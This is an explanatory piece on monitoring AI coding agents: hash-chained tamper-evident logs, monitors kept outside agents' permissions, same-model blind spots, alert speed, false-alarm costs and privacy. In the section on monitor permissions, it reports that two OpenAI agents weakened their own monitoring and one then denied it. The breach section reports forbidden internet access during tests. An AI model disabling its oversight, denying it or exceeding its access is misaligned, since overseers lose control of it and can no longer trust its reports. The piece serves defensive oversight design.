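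OpenAI exports records of this kind from Codex, including users' prompts, approvals, tool runs, use of MCP servers and network decisions. Within the company, an AI agent reads them alongside alerts from ordinary security software and separates expected behaviour from possible incidents. The prompts and approvals help explain why a program ran, information that a conventional log of started programs lacks.

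A record is only useful as evidence if nobody has changed it. One common method gives each entry a hash that also covers the hash before it:

hash of entry n = hash(contents of entry n + hash of entry n − 1).

Anyone who alters entry 3 has to recompute every later hash. The employer can detect the change by comparing the final hash with a copy stored elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found reports of such protection for few of the systems they reviewed. They also found no benchmark that tests whether a record covers the complete chain from request to result.

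### Keeping the monitor outside the agent's permissions

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened their own monitoring during routine coding work and that one had then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A monitor therefore has to run where the agent has no permission to switch it off or edit its records.

Claude Code's checker blocks changes to session transcripts by default, but it is a language model and can miss one. If the software also sends each entry to a server where the agent's account cannot change or delete anything, that copy is protected even when the checker errs. Likewise, an agent that maintains the company's messaging software should not be able to mute the channel that receives alerts about its own actions.

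A monitor with separate permissions can still share the agent's blind spots if both run on the same model. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code used one model for both the agent and the monitor, while Codex used two different OpenAI models. Codex's monitor missed more, but the products also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show whether using a different model is safer.

### Speed of response

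OpenAI found that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The monitoring was not running on the tests that led to the breach.

But people had received other warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June and that the company failed to act on several signs of trouble. OpenAI says that an internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders who responded to a related security incident in July did not know how significant that access was. Better detection would have helped only if the alert had reached someone with authority to stop the tests.

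OpenAI has since required staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing when unsure is sensible if it loses a few hours of computing and a breach could do far more damage. It would be harder to accept for an agent that runs a hospital's appointment system. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

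OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews a session within 30 minutes after it ends, according to IT Brief UK, which is a long time for an agent. The monitor can reveal a pattern across many sessions or limit the damage from a leaked password, but it cannot stop anything in the session it reviews. A faster version could eventually check actions before they run.

### Cost and privacy

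The two-stage design reduces the computation needed for Claude Code's check. In the March test, the fast filter cleared more than nine in ten harmless calls without the slower review. Each separate check still sends part of the conversation to a model and delays the action until the model responds. Anthropic says this overhead comes mainly from shell commands and network operations, because file reads and most project edits skip the check. Users on some individual and team plans no longer pay for this, but on business and API accounts separate checks count towards paid usage.

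When a check wrongly blocks a call, the agent usually tries something else and nobody has to intervene. A false alarm sent to a person takes up staff time, which can be more expensive than computing. Suppose a company's agents make a million harmless calls a day and its alerts have the same 0.4% false-positive rate. Staff would receive 4,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 333 hours, or the full working day of about 42 people. The company would have to accept more misses, use another model to sort the alerts, or send people only the most severe ones.

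Monitoring also collects sensitive material. A complete record of an agent's work can contain customer data, source code and whatever an employee typed in a hurry, which makes the log worth stealing. The log also shows what each employee asked for help with. Wang and colleagues list auditing that respects privacy as an unsolved research problem.

An employer can reduce the exposure by recording the name of each tool, the target and the decision, but not file contents. This record would show that an agent sent a file to an outside address, though perhaps not which customers were in it. If that matters, the employer could keep the contents separately for a few weeks, let only investigators open them, and log each time someone does.
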